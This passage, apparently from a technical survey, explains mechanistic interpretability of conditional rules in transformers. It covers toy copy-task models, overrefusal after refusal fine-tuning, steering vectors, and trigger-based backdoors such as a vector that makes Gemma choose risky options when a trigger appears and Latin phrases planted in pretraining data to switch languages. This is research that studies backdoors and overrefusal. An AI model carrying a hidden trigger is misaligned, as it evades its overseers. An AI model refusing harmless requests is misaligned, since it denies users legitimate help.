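Each prompt contains five strings of five random symbols, each followed by a colon. The first four also have a label after the colon, which is either the first symbol of the string (copy-first) or the last (copy-last). Every label in a prompt follows the same rule. After "kqzbn:k", "fhdsi:f", "owrxc:o" and "vutpl:v", the correct continuation of "jaegm:" is "j". If the labels were "n", "i", "c" and "l", it would be "m".

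Any of the 50 symbols can be a label under either rule, so no single token is the condition, and the model has to compare a label with the string before it. One such comparison is enough to identify the rule, unless the string begins and ends with the same symbol. Comparing and then copying takes two steps of attention, which explains why one-layer models failed at this task. The main experiments used two-layer models with four heads in each layer.

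The balanced curriculum split training sequences equally between the two rules throughout training. In the imbalanced curriculum, copy-last made up 90 percent of sequences for the first 10 epochs, fell steadily to 50 percent by epoch 90, and stayed there for the last 30 epochs. About two thirds of all sequences in the imbalanced curriculum were therefore copy-last, so the totals for each rule differed between the two curricula, unlike in the five-rule experiment.

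All 100 imbalanced models learned to solve both tasks on new sequences with at least 90 percent accuracy, but only 22 of the 100 balanced models did. The others stayed near 50 percent, the score for copying the first or last symbol at random. Their training loss kept falling because they were memorising the 20,000 training sequences. Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because when the researchers drew new sequences for every epoch, 19 of 20 imbalanced models learned the tasks and none of the 20 balanced ones did.

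All five models also learned both tasks with a constant 85 to 15 split, though more slowly, so the mixture doesn't have to change during training. An uneven mixture makes a model learn one task before the other, while the successful balanced models learned both at about the same time.

The comparisons below include only models that solve both tasks. All 100 imbalanced models qualify, but only a minority of the balanced ones do (22), and those may be unusual in other ways too.

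### Removing attention in layer 2

To find out what each task needs, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the attention block in layer 2 with its average over the test sequences. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) preferred such a mean ablation to setting the output to zero, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average. The average keeps what the prompts share and removes what varies between them, including which rule applies.

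| Accuracy without layer 2 attention | Copy-first | Copy-last |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced curriculum | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced curriculum | 2.06% | 99.1% |

With the block in place, all four accuracies were above 98 percent. Bruijns and colleagues conclude that the balanced models use one shared circuit for both tasks and that the imbalanced models use partly separate ones.

The imbalanced models seem to copy the last symbol by default and to need attention in layer 2 only to override that default. A model that always copied the last symbol would score 100 percent on copy-last and 2 percent on copy-first, since the first and last symbols of a random string match one time in 50. The imbalanced models scored almost exactly that without the block. Early in training, they also gave most of their probability to the last symbol even on copy-first prompts, which fits this reading. The balanced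 models, with no such default, scored roughly what a model would score if it copied one of the two symbols regardless of which one the prompt called for.

Copy-last still works after the ablation because it is the default, which requires no information about the labels. Neither group of models could still switch between the rules after the block was removed.

### Direct logit attribution

A second method measures which components write the answer. Since the residual stream is a sum, the logit of the right symbol $y$ splits into one part per component:

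$$\mathrm{DLA}_i(y) = \frac{(c_i\odot\gamma)\cdot u_y}{\sigma(h)}.$$

Here $c_i$ is what component $i$ adds to the stream at the final position, and $u_y$ is the output matrix's vector for $y$. The other two terms account for the last normalisation step. $\sigma(h)$ is the standard deviation of the entries in the whole stream, and $\gamma$ holds a learned scale for each entry, with $\odot$ denoting entry-by-entry multiplication. If the numerator is 6 for attention and 1 for the feed-forward network, and $\sigma(h)$ is 2, then attention contributes 3 to the logit and the feed-forward network contributes 0.5. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution.

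In the balanced models, attention in layer 2 contributed strongly to the right answer on both tasks, and the feed-forward network in that layer contributed almost nothing. In the imbalanced models, attention contributed mostly on copy-first and the feed-forward network mostly on copy-last.

Direct logit attribution doesn't measure indirect effects. If attention in layer 1 moves the last symbol to the final position and the feed-forward network in layer 2 turns it into a prediction, the method attributes the prediction only to the feed-forward network. Later components can also erase what earlier ones wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes such a case in a four-layer transformer, and recommends testing prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching, which also captures indirect effects.

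### Restoring queries, keys and values separately

Bruijns and colleagues did add patching, and in a finer form than in the five-rule experiment, where they replaced the output of a whole attention block. They took a prompt that a model solved correctly and made a corrupted copy by changing only the four labels to fit the other rule. On the corrupted copy, the models gave the other rule's answer. The researchers then restored one ingredient of layer 2 from the correct run and measured

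$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{patched}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{corrupt}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

For example, the balanced models were 99.6 percent accurate on clean copy-first prompts and 2.7 percent accurate on corrupted ones. Restoring the keys raised accuracy on the corrupted prompts to 99.4 percent, which recovered 96.7 of the 96.9 percentage points lost, or 99.8 percent.

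| Restored in layer 2 | Balanced: copy-first | Balanced: copy-last | Imbalanced: copy-first | Imbalanced: copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Keys | 99.8% | 99.3% | 81.2% | 39.0% |
| Values | 0.7% | 0.5% | 19.7% | 19.3% |
| Keys and values | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Feed-forward input | 0.2% | 0.1% | 54.9% | 89.3% |

Restoring the keys changes how well each token matches the final position's query, but each token still passes on the same value as in the corrupted run. The patch can therefore affect the answer only through the attention weights. In the balanced models, then, the labels determine the answer by changing where the final position attends. It attends to the position that supplies "j" under copy-first and to the one that supplies "m" under copy-last.

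For this to work, the keys of the fifth string must depend on the labels of the first four. The fifth string's tokens probably pick up information about the rule in layer 1, although the experiment did not test the keys of individual positions. If so, the final position need not attend to any label. Its attention to the labels could be close to zero, and blocking that attention could have no effect, even though the labels determine the answer.

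The row for queries supports this account. A query in layer 2 depends on the information the final position received in layer 1, and restoring it changed nothing, alone or together with the keys. So the final position seems to contain almost no information about the labels before layer 2.

A condition can also act through the query. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small with the sentences described earlier, in which John gives a drink to someone and the right completion is "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to change the query at the final position, so the heads that copy a name attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". In both cases the condition redirects attention, but in GPT-2 small information about the condition must first reach the final position.

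In the last row of the table, the feed-forward network's input in the correct run already includes the output of attention in the same layer, so a high recovery does not mean that the information bypassed attention. On copy-first, the imbalanced models recovered 54.9 percent this way but scored only 2 percent without attention in layer 2. The network must have received the information about the rule from that attention block.

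The imbalanced models also vary widely around their averages. The standard deviations for keys and for the feed-forward input range from 21 to 37 percentage points, compared with less than one point in the balanced models. Some imbalanced models may well solve copy-last mainly through the keys, so the separation into two routes describes the group on average but may not describe each model.

### Sufficient without being necessary

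In the imbalanced models, restoring keys and values together fully restored copy-last, although removing the whole attention block had barely affected it. This matches the OR gate described earlier. According to Bruijns and colleagues, attention in layer 2 can solve copy-last but does not have to, because attention in layer 1 has already brought the last symbol to the final position, where the layer 2 feed-forward network can use it.

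Another possible explanation is the default described above. On a corrupted copy-last prompt, the labels indicate copy-first, and attention in layer 2 overrides the default. Restoring the right keys and values removes the override, so the model goes back to copying the last symbol without attention having to contribute anything towards "m".

A complete recovery was also almost inevitable, whatever the model had learned. The two prompts differ only in their labels, and in layer 1 the final position receives almost no information about them. Once the keys and values in layer 2 come from the correct run, the rest of the computation is therefore nearly identical to that run. Removing the feed-forward network in layer 2 while keeping the attention would better test whether attention alone can solve copy-last.

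### Refusing one task

Developers use refusal fine-tuning to teach models to decline harmful requests, but the models often also decline requests they should answer, which is called overrefusal. Bruijns and colleagues built a small version of this fine-tuning by training their models to answer with a special refusal token whenever one of the two rules applied. The task to refuse supplied 90 percent of the fine-tuning sequences, and the task to keep supplied the other 10 percent, with the usual answers. They trained for three epochs at a thirtieth of the original learning rate.

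The models from both curricula learned to refuse the intended task. The imbalanced models rarely refused the other task at any point, while the balanced models often refused it early in fine-tuning. This happened whichever task the researchers chose for refusal. The balanced models' accuracy on the other task dropped and then recovered, but a developer who stopped fine-tuning early would have ended up with a model that refuses too much.

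The data mixture makes some overrefusal likely in any model that cannot distinguish the tasks. Such a model would minimise its loss by giving refusal a probability of about 90 percent on every prompt. It can reduce its loss further only by distinguishing the two kinds of prompt at the place where it selects its answer.

Before fine-tuning, the balanced models barely distinguished the two tasks at the final position. Their vectors there for the two tasks had a cosine similarity close to 1, compared with close to 0 in the imbalanced models. A linear classifier could reliably read the rule from the final position only in the later layers of the imbalanced models. This fits the results for the keys. If the rule only determines which symbol the final position fetches, that position receives "j" or "m" but almost no information about the rule that selected it, which is enough to copy a symbol but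 not to decide whether to refuse.

To find where the refusal came from, the researchers ran a fine-tuned model on a prompt it should refuse, saved parts of layer 2, and patched them into a run on the same strings with the other rule's labels. In the balanced models, the keys alone triggered refusal and the feed-forward network had no effect. In the imbalanced models, keys, values and the feed-forward network all contributed. Fine-tuning had thus built refusal on the components that mattered most for the original tasks, rather than simply adding a separate switch at the output. In the balanced models, both tasks depended on the same components, so a change meant for one could easily affect the other.

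### Does specialisation predict overrefusal?

If shared components cause overrefusal, models with more specialised components should overrefuse less. Bruijns and colleagues tested this across many learning rates, batch sizes, network widths and other settings. To measure specialisation, they ablated each component in turn and added up the absolute differences in accuracy between the two tasks. By the averages given earlier, attention in layer 2 would add about 97 points to this score in an imbalanced model and 9 in a balanced one. For overrefusal, they used the worse task's highest rate during fine-tuning.

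Specialisation and overrefusal had a correlation of −0.70 in two-layer models but only −0.21 in four-layer models. Squaring these values shows that a linear fit based on specialisation accounts for 49 percent of the variation in overrefusal with two layers and about 4 percent with four.

Even the stronger correlation may not be causal, because it pools the curricula. If imbalanced models are more specialised and, for some unrelated reason, overrefuse less, the two will correlate in the pooled data even if neither affects the other. However, some balanced models happened to develop specialised components, and those models also overrefused less, which is better evidence for the proposed explanation.

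The paper does not explain the drop from two layers to four. One possibility is that ablating single components measures specialisation poorly in deeper models. Suppose copy-first can run through layer 2 or layer 3, and copy-last has two other routes. Removing any one component would then leave both accuracies unchanged, and the model would score zero even though its two tasks share no route.

Redundant routes of this kind exist in larger models. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main name-copying heads does little damage because eight others take over. Gong and colleagues tried to find those eight backups with standard measures of importance in the intact model, but the best measure reached an AUROC of only 0.665. When they instead measured how much each head's importance grew after removing the main heads, the AUROC rose to 0.941.

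Backups usually replace only part of what is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70 percent from McGrath and colleagues and point out that the main component therefore still shows an effect. But that effect is measured in logits, and the specialisation score uses accuracy. If the right symbol leads by 10 logits, and removing a component reduces the lead by 6 but a backup restores 4, the symbol still leads by 8 and accuracy does not change.

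The score also treats an attention block as one unit. If two of a block's four heads serve copy-first and the other two serve copy-last, the block looks completely shared even though its heads are specialised. Applying Gong and colleagues' approach to single heads in the four-layer models could show how much of the drop comes from the measurement.

Alternatively, shared components may matter less for overrefusal in deeper networks. The imbalanced curriculum still broadly reduced overrefusal with four layers, so it may work partly through something the score does not measure. Either way, a specialisation score based on whole blocks is a poor indicator of overrefusal at four layers, and there is no reason to expect it to be a better one in a model with dozens of layers.

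### Overrefusal in larger models

Evidence from larger models supports the broader idea that refusal spreads between prompts that a model processes similarly. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As the models refused more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about eliminating jobs at a company. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes even rose temporarily to about 10 percent.

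The researchers measured how strongly a training step on one prompt changes the output for another. This influence was high between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes, and ordinary fine-tuning did not reduce it. Overrefusal fell when they trained the models to represent the two kinds of prompt differently before training them to refuse. This resembles the copy result, in which models that already distinguished the two tasks could learn to refuse one with little effect on the other.

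Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced the spread to harmless parts of the harmful training prompts, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video". They removed the harmful intent from these prompts and tested what remained on a version of Llama 3 without safety training. The model refused 3.6 percent of these stripped prompts before fine-tuning and 71 percent afterwards, even though general harmless instructions had 80 percent of the weight in training. With 248 harmless examples built from the harmful prompts themselves, the model refused 1 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 96 percent when it trained on about 22,000 general instructions. However, its defence against harmful requests was somewhat weaker. In the copy task, the kept examples also resemble the refused ones as closely as possible, which may be why the balanced models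 recovered with only 10 percent of them.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found evidence that refusal builds on existing components. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, small groups of feed-forward neurons supported refusal before any safety training. Several searches in the same model found different groups that worked equally well but overlapped by only 26 percent on average, which is another sign of redundant routes. Restricting safety training to one such group lowered the refusal rate on harmless prompts by an average of 58 percent compared with a standard method that updates the model more broadly.

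The drop in overrefusal may come simply from changing fewer weights, rather than from targeting the existing route. Averaged over the three models and two training methods, the models refused 16.2 percent of harmless prompts with the standard method, 6.7 percent with the targeted one, and 4.5 percent when training updated an equally small number of randomly chosen neurons. Choosing the right neurons did, however, help the models refuse harmful requests.

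## How fine-tuning changes what the final position attends to

In the copy task, refusal used routes that the model already had. Fine-tuning can also redirect a route, even without changing any attention parameters, because a head computes its query from the residual stream. If fine-tuning makes a feed-forward network add something new to the stream at the final position, the queries there change in every later layer, and a head may start attending to a condition token that used to get little weight. Comparing attention parameters before and after fine-tuning would not reveal this change.

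### Adapters and steering vectors

Much of the evidence comes from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap and widely used form of fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction beside it. For an input $x$, the layer then computes

$$xW + s\,xAB,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale, $A$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a vector of the right size. Researchers call $r$ the adapter's rank. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, while an adapter of rank 64 for the same matrix has 512,000.

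With rank 1, $xA$ is a single number and $B$ is a single vector, so the adapter can only add a multiple of $B$. If that multiple hardly varies, the adapter acts like a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. They can train this vector directly or compute it as the difference between the model's average states on two contrasting sets of prompts.

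In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that even rank-64 adapters can behave this way. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on tasks whose examples imply a conclusion without stating it. In one task, the model learned to pick the riskier of two options and was then tested on whether it would describe itself as risk-seeking. In another, it learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and had to work out which city this was. The adapters changed only feed-forward networks, and the researchers analyzed single-layer adapters most closely.

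The researchers measured what an adapter contributed by subtracting the layer's output without it from the output with it. They did this at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these differences had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter added vectors along almost the same line, even though it could have added a different vector at each position. Steering vectors that the researchers trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on these tasks.

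In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results in models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. A model trained on insecure code described its own code as insecure in 82 percent of answers with rank-32 adapters in all layers, 85 percent with one rank-1 adapter on one feed-forward layer, and 87 percent with one trained vector. On a harder task, a game in which the model tries to make a user say "spring", the two smaller interventions did worse than the rank-32 adapters, and the corresponding figures were 68, 56 and 61 percent.

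### A constant vector with a conditional effect

Wang and colleagues trained one steering vector to make Gemma choose the risky option if the system prompt contained a trigger, and the safe option otherwise. They added the vector at the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was there, and accuracy on new examples of the same kind was about 1.0. A constant push towards risk may be enough for a model that always prefers risk, but a backdoor like this one seems to require more, because the model has to behave differently depending on the prompt.

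The vector is the same for every prompt, so it cannot contain the condition. The difference in behaviour must come from how the rest of the model responds to it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the query at the last token so that this position attends to the trigger, where some value vector happens to promote the risky answer. The model has hundreds of heads, so training could plausibly find one where this works.

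Let $x$ be the stream at the final position and $v$ the steering vector. Leaving out normalisation, the score for an earlier token $j$ changes from $xW_Q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ to

$$\frac{(x+v)W_Q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{xW_Q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \delta_j, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{vW_Q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The causal mask prevents $v$ from affecting earlier tokens, so their keys are the same with and without it. The vector therefore has to work with whatever key the original model computes at the trigger. After the softmax, the new attention weights are

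$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j e^{\delta_j}}{\sum_m \alpha_m e^{\delta_m}}.$$

Suppose the trigger's key matches $vW_Q$ well enough to raise its score by 3, while the other tokens' scores stay the same:

| Token | Weight before | Score shift | Weight × $e^{\text{shift}}$ | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Trigger | 0.05 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| All others | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

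The third column sums to 1.95, so the trigger's attention weight is 1.00 / 1.95, or 0.51. If the trigger's value vector adds 4 to the logit of the risky answer at full weight, its contribution rises from 0.2 to about 2.1. If the trigger is replaced with a neutral phrase whose key does not match $vW_Q$, the phrase's shift is 0 and all attention weights stay the same, even though the model has received the same vector.

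Shifts in the tokens' attention scores change the attention weights only if they differ between tokens. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) derives that adding a vector directly to the queries multiplies the ratio between two tokens' weights by $e^{\delta_i-\delta_j}$, where $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ are the shifts in their scores. If every other token's score in the example also rose by 1, the trigger's weight would be 0.28 instead of 0.51. If every token's score rose by 3, the weights would stay as they were before the shift.

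The same reasoning applies to an adapter that adds $v$ at every token, as a nearly constant LoRA adapter would. In the next layer, all keys shift by the same vector $vW_K$. This adds the same amount to every score, which the softmax cancels. All values shift by $vW_V$, which adds a constant to the head's output because the weights sum to 1. So only the change in the query can redirect attention. However, in models that rotate queries and keys by position, the shift in the keys does not cancel exactly.

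Normalisation makes the derivation approximate too. If $x$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 5 at a right angle to it, their sum has length 11.2. Rescaling this sum to length 10 reduces both the original scores and the shift by about 11 percent, so the shift of 3 becomes 2.7. Gemma also normalises the feed-forward output before adding it to the stream. Wang and colleagues inserted their vector before that step, so its contribution to the stream was not perfectly constant.

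### Restoring the original queries

A constant vector could also have a conditional effect without changing attention. Earlier layers may have moved information about the trigger to the final position before the vector enters. Suppose this information adds 1 to the input of a later feed-forward neuron, the vector adds another 1, and the neuron responds only above 1.5. The neuron would then respond only if the trigger is present and the vector is active.

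Wang and colleagues tested the attention explanation by patching. They ran the model with the steering vector but replaced its queries at the last token with those from the original model. When they did this in all layers, the backdoor stopped working, as measured by the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers. The neuron in the example above would have kept working, so the result suggests that the changed queries matter.

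The researchers call this evidence preliminary. They did not report the attention weight on the trigger with and without the vector, so the extra attention could be going to another token that carries information about the trigger, such as a punctuation mark after it. Recording the weights and then blocking the link to the trigger would settle this.

The result also concerns a vector that the researchers trained directly. Ordinary fine-tuning may install the backdoor in some other way, since their comparison of vectors at 40 tokens covers the other tasks but not the backdoor. The model also failed the wider test of whether it could report having a backdoor, with accuracy below the original model's, although the LoRA adapters failed too. The vector produced the conditional behaviour on familiar kinds of prompt without giving the model a usable description of it.

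### Steering through attention and around it

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measures how adding steering vectors to the queries changes attention. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80 percent of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, and stronger steering moved more of it. This shift may explain why steering also harms reasoning and retrieval. Removing the parts of the vector that interact most with differences between keys restored general performance but eliminated most of the steering effect. A vector that redirects attention to a trigger could have similar side effects on prompts without the trigger.

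A vector in the queries can act only through attention, while one in the residual stream can also act in other ways. Attention seems to matter little for some behaviours without a trigger. *What Drives Representation Steering* (2026) reports that steering refusal worked mainly through the values, and that freezing the attention weights had little effect on it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a vector near the last layer could improve mathematical reasoning equally well when inserted after the attention block. These results are consistent with the backdoor experiment, because a behaviour that should occur on every prompt does not require the model to find a condition.

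A change at the earlier token can also redirect attention, by altering keys instead of queries. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector at one of ten marked tokens and asked the model which one they had altered. Gemma 3 12B answered correctly 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing, but the concepts tested were selected because they worked well. The change increased attention from the final position to the altered token in one or two heads of a later layer. When the researchers redirected these heads to a different token, the model most often reported that token instead, although this effect was weaker in Gemma than in the other two models.

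The extra attention went to the token just after the altered one, so measuring attention only to the altered token would have missed it. Measuring attention only to a trigger could miss a similar effect if the following token gathers the trigger's information first.

### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

The steering vector for the backdoor depends on keys and values that the original model already computes. Other studies also suggest that fine-tuning often reuses existing parts of the model. For instance, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) notes that language-switching triggers reuse existing language heads, and suggests this may be why such behaviours are hard to remove.

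Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared one mechanism in Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it: Vicuna, trained on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat, both trained on arithmetic. They gave the models prompts that list the contents of seven boxes, in statements such as "The apple is in box F", and end with "Box F contains the". The label "F" is the condition, and "apple" is the target.

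In Llama-7B, they found 72 heads in four groups that together perform the task. The first group collects information at the earlier "F", and the second uses it at the last "F" to detect the position of the matching object. The third carries this position to the final token, where it changes the queries of the fourth group, whose heads attend to "apple" and copy it. The condition therefore works by changing the query, as in the derivation above, but here the change depends on the prompt. From the final position, the fourth group attends mostly to the target, not to the condition.

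Prakash and colleagues then replaced the output of every other head with its average and tested whether the same 72 heads were enough in each model:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

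Guessing would give 0.14, and random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero, so the original mechanism was clearly still present after fine-tuning. But arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, and the original 72 heads account for only 6 or 7 of those points. A search of the arithmetic models from scratch found 175 heads, roughly including the original 72. The additional heads had the same functions, so fine-tuning seems to have extended the mechanism as well as strengthened it.

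To find out which step had improved, they copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and copying those of the heads that carry the position also helped considerably. But the fetching heads' output depends on their queries, which depend on everything the earlier groups of heads do, so copying it cannot separate better attention to "apple" from a better vector at "apple". Copying queries, keys and values one at a time, as Bruijns and colleagues did in the copy task, could separate the two.

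Nobody had trained these models on boxes, so the study shows how an existing ability improves as a by-product. It provides less evidence about a rule that contradicts the model's earlier behaviour.

### A switch between context and prior knowledge

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, trained a conditional behaviour directly. A prompt might state that Paris is in England, ask where Paris is, and tell the model either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. That instruction is the condition, and it determines whether the right answer is "France" or "England". They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples with adapters only in the attention blocks, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' set-up.

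The researchers then patched attention outputs at the last token between two prompts that differed only in the instruction. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, but the answer from the context reached a high probability only after layer 24. The final position therefore seems to receive the instruction well before it retrieves the corresponding answer.

At layer 16, they looked for a single direction that represents this choice. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $h$ is the stream at the last token, they replaced $h$ with

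$$\tilde h = h - (h\cdot u)\,u + c\,u,$$

using $c=6$ for the context and $c=-6$ for prior knowledge. This sets the component along $u$ to a chosen value and leaves everything else unchanged. If $h\cdot u$ is 2, for example, the intervention adds $4u$ to select the context or $-8u$ to select prior knowledge.

A question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in both modes. The fine-tuned model scored 95 percent with written instructions and 83 percent with this one component set instead. The same direction also worked in the instruct model that had never been fine-tuned on this task, which scored 73 percent, far above its score with written instructions. The base model, which had no instruction training, scored 0 percent without examples in the prompt. With ten examples, the intervention worked better in the base model than in the fine-tuned one.

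Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model to set an existing switch according to the instruction. Minder and colleagues also found such directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. Across versions of Llama, accuracy had a correlation of 0.908 with how far apart the two instructions lay along the direction. Minder and colleagues did not compare attention weights before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the final position attends more to the instruction or receives a more useful vector from it. They also did not test whether the switch changes later queries, which is one way a constant change at layer 16 could determine which answer layer 24 retrieves.

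### Instruction vectors

Instructions can also reach the final position through a token that summarises them. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters in three versions: base, after supervised fine-tuning, and after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They gave the models different instructions about the same word, such as to produce its antonym or its comparative form.

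The researchers took the stream at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop, and patched it into a prompt with a filler token in place of the instruction. They measured the change in the right answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top prediction, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for the tenth. The full stop carried information about the task. For the question of whether an animal can fly, patching at the best pair of layers raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17 in the 1-billion-parameter base model, by 0.05 after supervised fine-tuning and by 0.04 after preference training. These gains are modest, but the one in the base model shows that the vectors exist before any instruction training.

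Patching two layers together often had more effect than the sum of their separate effects, which resembles the AND gate described earlier. For antonyms in the small supervised model, however, patching layer 3 alone gave a gain of 0.14, and adding layer 14 or 15 did not increase it.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced which heads link the full stop to the right answer. These heads were nearly the same across several instructions in the first four layers but differed in later layers. The researchers conclude that the vector selects a route through the later layers, and that a base model can form the vector but needs instruction training to use it as a selector. This evidence is weaker than the patching results because the tracing covered only the smallest models, followed only the token each head attended to most, and involved no intervention.

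In measurements of attention to a long condition, the full stop may matter more than the words. The instruction about flying has two sentences, and the second only asks for "yes" or "no". More of the traced routes began at the first full stop, where the task was already fully stated, than at any other single token.

### Comparing attention before and after fine-tuning

Two studies from 2026 measured how attention itself changes. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned all weights of four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each head, they compared the attention weights of the original and fine-tuned models using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

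$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{\text{before}}\,\log\frac{\alpha_{ij}^{\text{before}}}{\alpha_{ij}^{\text{after}}},$$

which is 0 if nothing has changed. They averaged it over all positions $i$, all test texts and all heads in a layer.

The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones that mattered most for the task. The researchers estimated the importance of each connection between components by using gradients to predict how much the output would change if they corrupted it, and checked the selected connections by patching. The important connections were concentrated in fewer layers than the changes in attention. So a large change in a layer's attention map is a poor guide to where a fine-tuned behaviour is.

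Because this result is an average over positions, it is limited evidence about conditional rules. In the earlier example, the trigger's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.51, which gives a divergence of 0.52 at the final position. If attention doesn't change at the other 99 positions in a 100-token text, the average is only 0.005. A change large enough to switch the model's answer would therefore barely affect the average, while a shift in the attention sink at many positions could dominate it. Sinks may explain part of the high averages in Llama-3.2-1B, which are between about 7 and 10, compared with 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B.

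Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, partly avoided both problems. They studied RankLLaMA-7B, a version of Llama-2 that scores how well a document answers a search query. They excluded the first token, which was the attention sink, and measured the share of the remaining attention going to particular kinds of token pairs. After fine-tuning, document tokens attended more to the query in layers 8 to 22, and attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19. Attention between identical words mostly fell.

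The researchers also restored the original attention parameters in parts of the network while keeping the fine-tuned feed-forward networks. Restoring them in layers 10 to 18 hurt performance most. Keeping the fine-tuned attention in only six consecutive layers of this region raised the ranking score by more than 0.4 over the original model, out of a total gain of 0.71. Changes to the attention parameters clearly mattered here, unlike in the steering experiments.

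The window does not necessarily account for the whole 0.4 gain, because the fine-tuned feed-forward networks were active throughout. There is no comparison with a model that has fine-tuned feed-forward networks and original attention in every layer. For most layers, keeping the fine-tuned attention in that layer alone gave nearly the same gain, which suggests that the feed-forward networks supplied much of it. Perlman and colleagues describe the link between the new attention patterns and better ranking as a correlation.

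Fine-tuning can also change what information a head carries without changing where it attends. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found that, in a one-layer model, fine-tuning hardly changed the matrices that determine what heads carry from the subject but greatly changed those for the relation.

For a conditional rule, the most informative comparison would measure attention from only the final position in the base and fine-tuned models, with the trigger and with a neutral phrase in its place. Suppose fine-tuning raises the attention weight on the trigger from 0.05 to 0.51, while the weight on the neutral phrase stays at 0.05. Fine-tuning has then redirected attention to the condition, whether by changing the attention parameters or the residual stream. Restoring the original queries would show whether the behaviour depends on this redirected attention.

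## Trigger phrases in models of 1 to 24 billion parameters

In a large model, researchers can practically compare a trigger with a neutral phrase in its place if they know exactly which phrase the model learned. Kulumba and colleagues give two reasons for using a harmless trigger. Training on harmful examples can spoil a model's behaviour on prompts without the trigger, and harmful output is hard to score precisely. A language switch is easy to score, for example by comparing the logits of common French and English tokens.

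*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes three English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters (later papers call the smallest one 1B). Their training data included English texts that break off at a three-word Latin phrase and continue in another language. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the models to French, and a second phrase switches them to German. The French trigger worked in 91.2 percent of cases in the smallest model, 98.9 percent in the 8B model and 99.3 percent in the 24B model, and the German trigger worked almost as often.

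The models learned these triggers in pretraining, not fine-tuning, so the triggers show how a large model applies a learned condition but not how fine-tuning would have installed it. The triggers made up only about a million of the 2 to 4 trillion training tokens, and the models saw each example once. Models do seem to need some minimum amount of trigger data. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) also tested the Apertus models, whose pretraining data contained a German trigger in just 50 conversations, each repeated twice, and found no reliable switching.

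### Real triggers against fake ones

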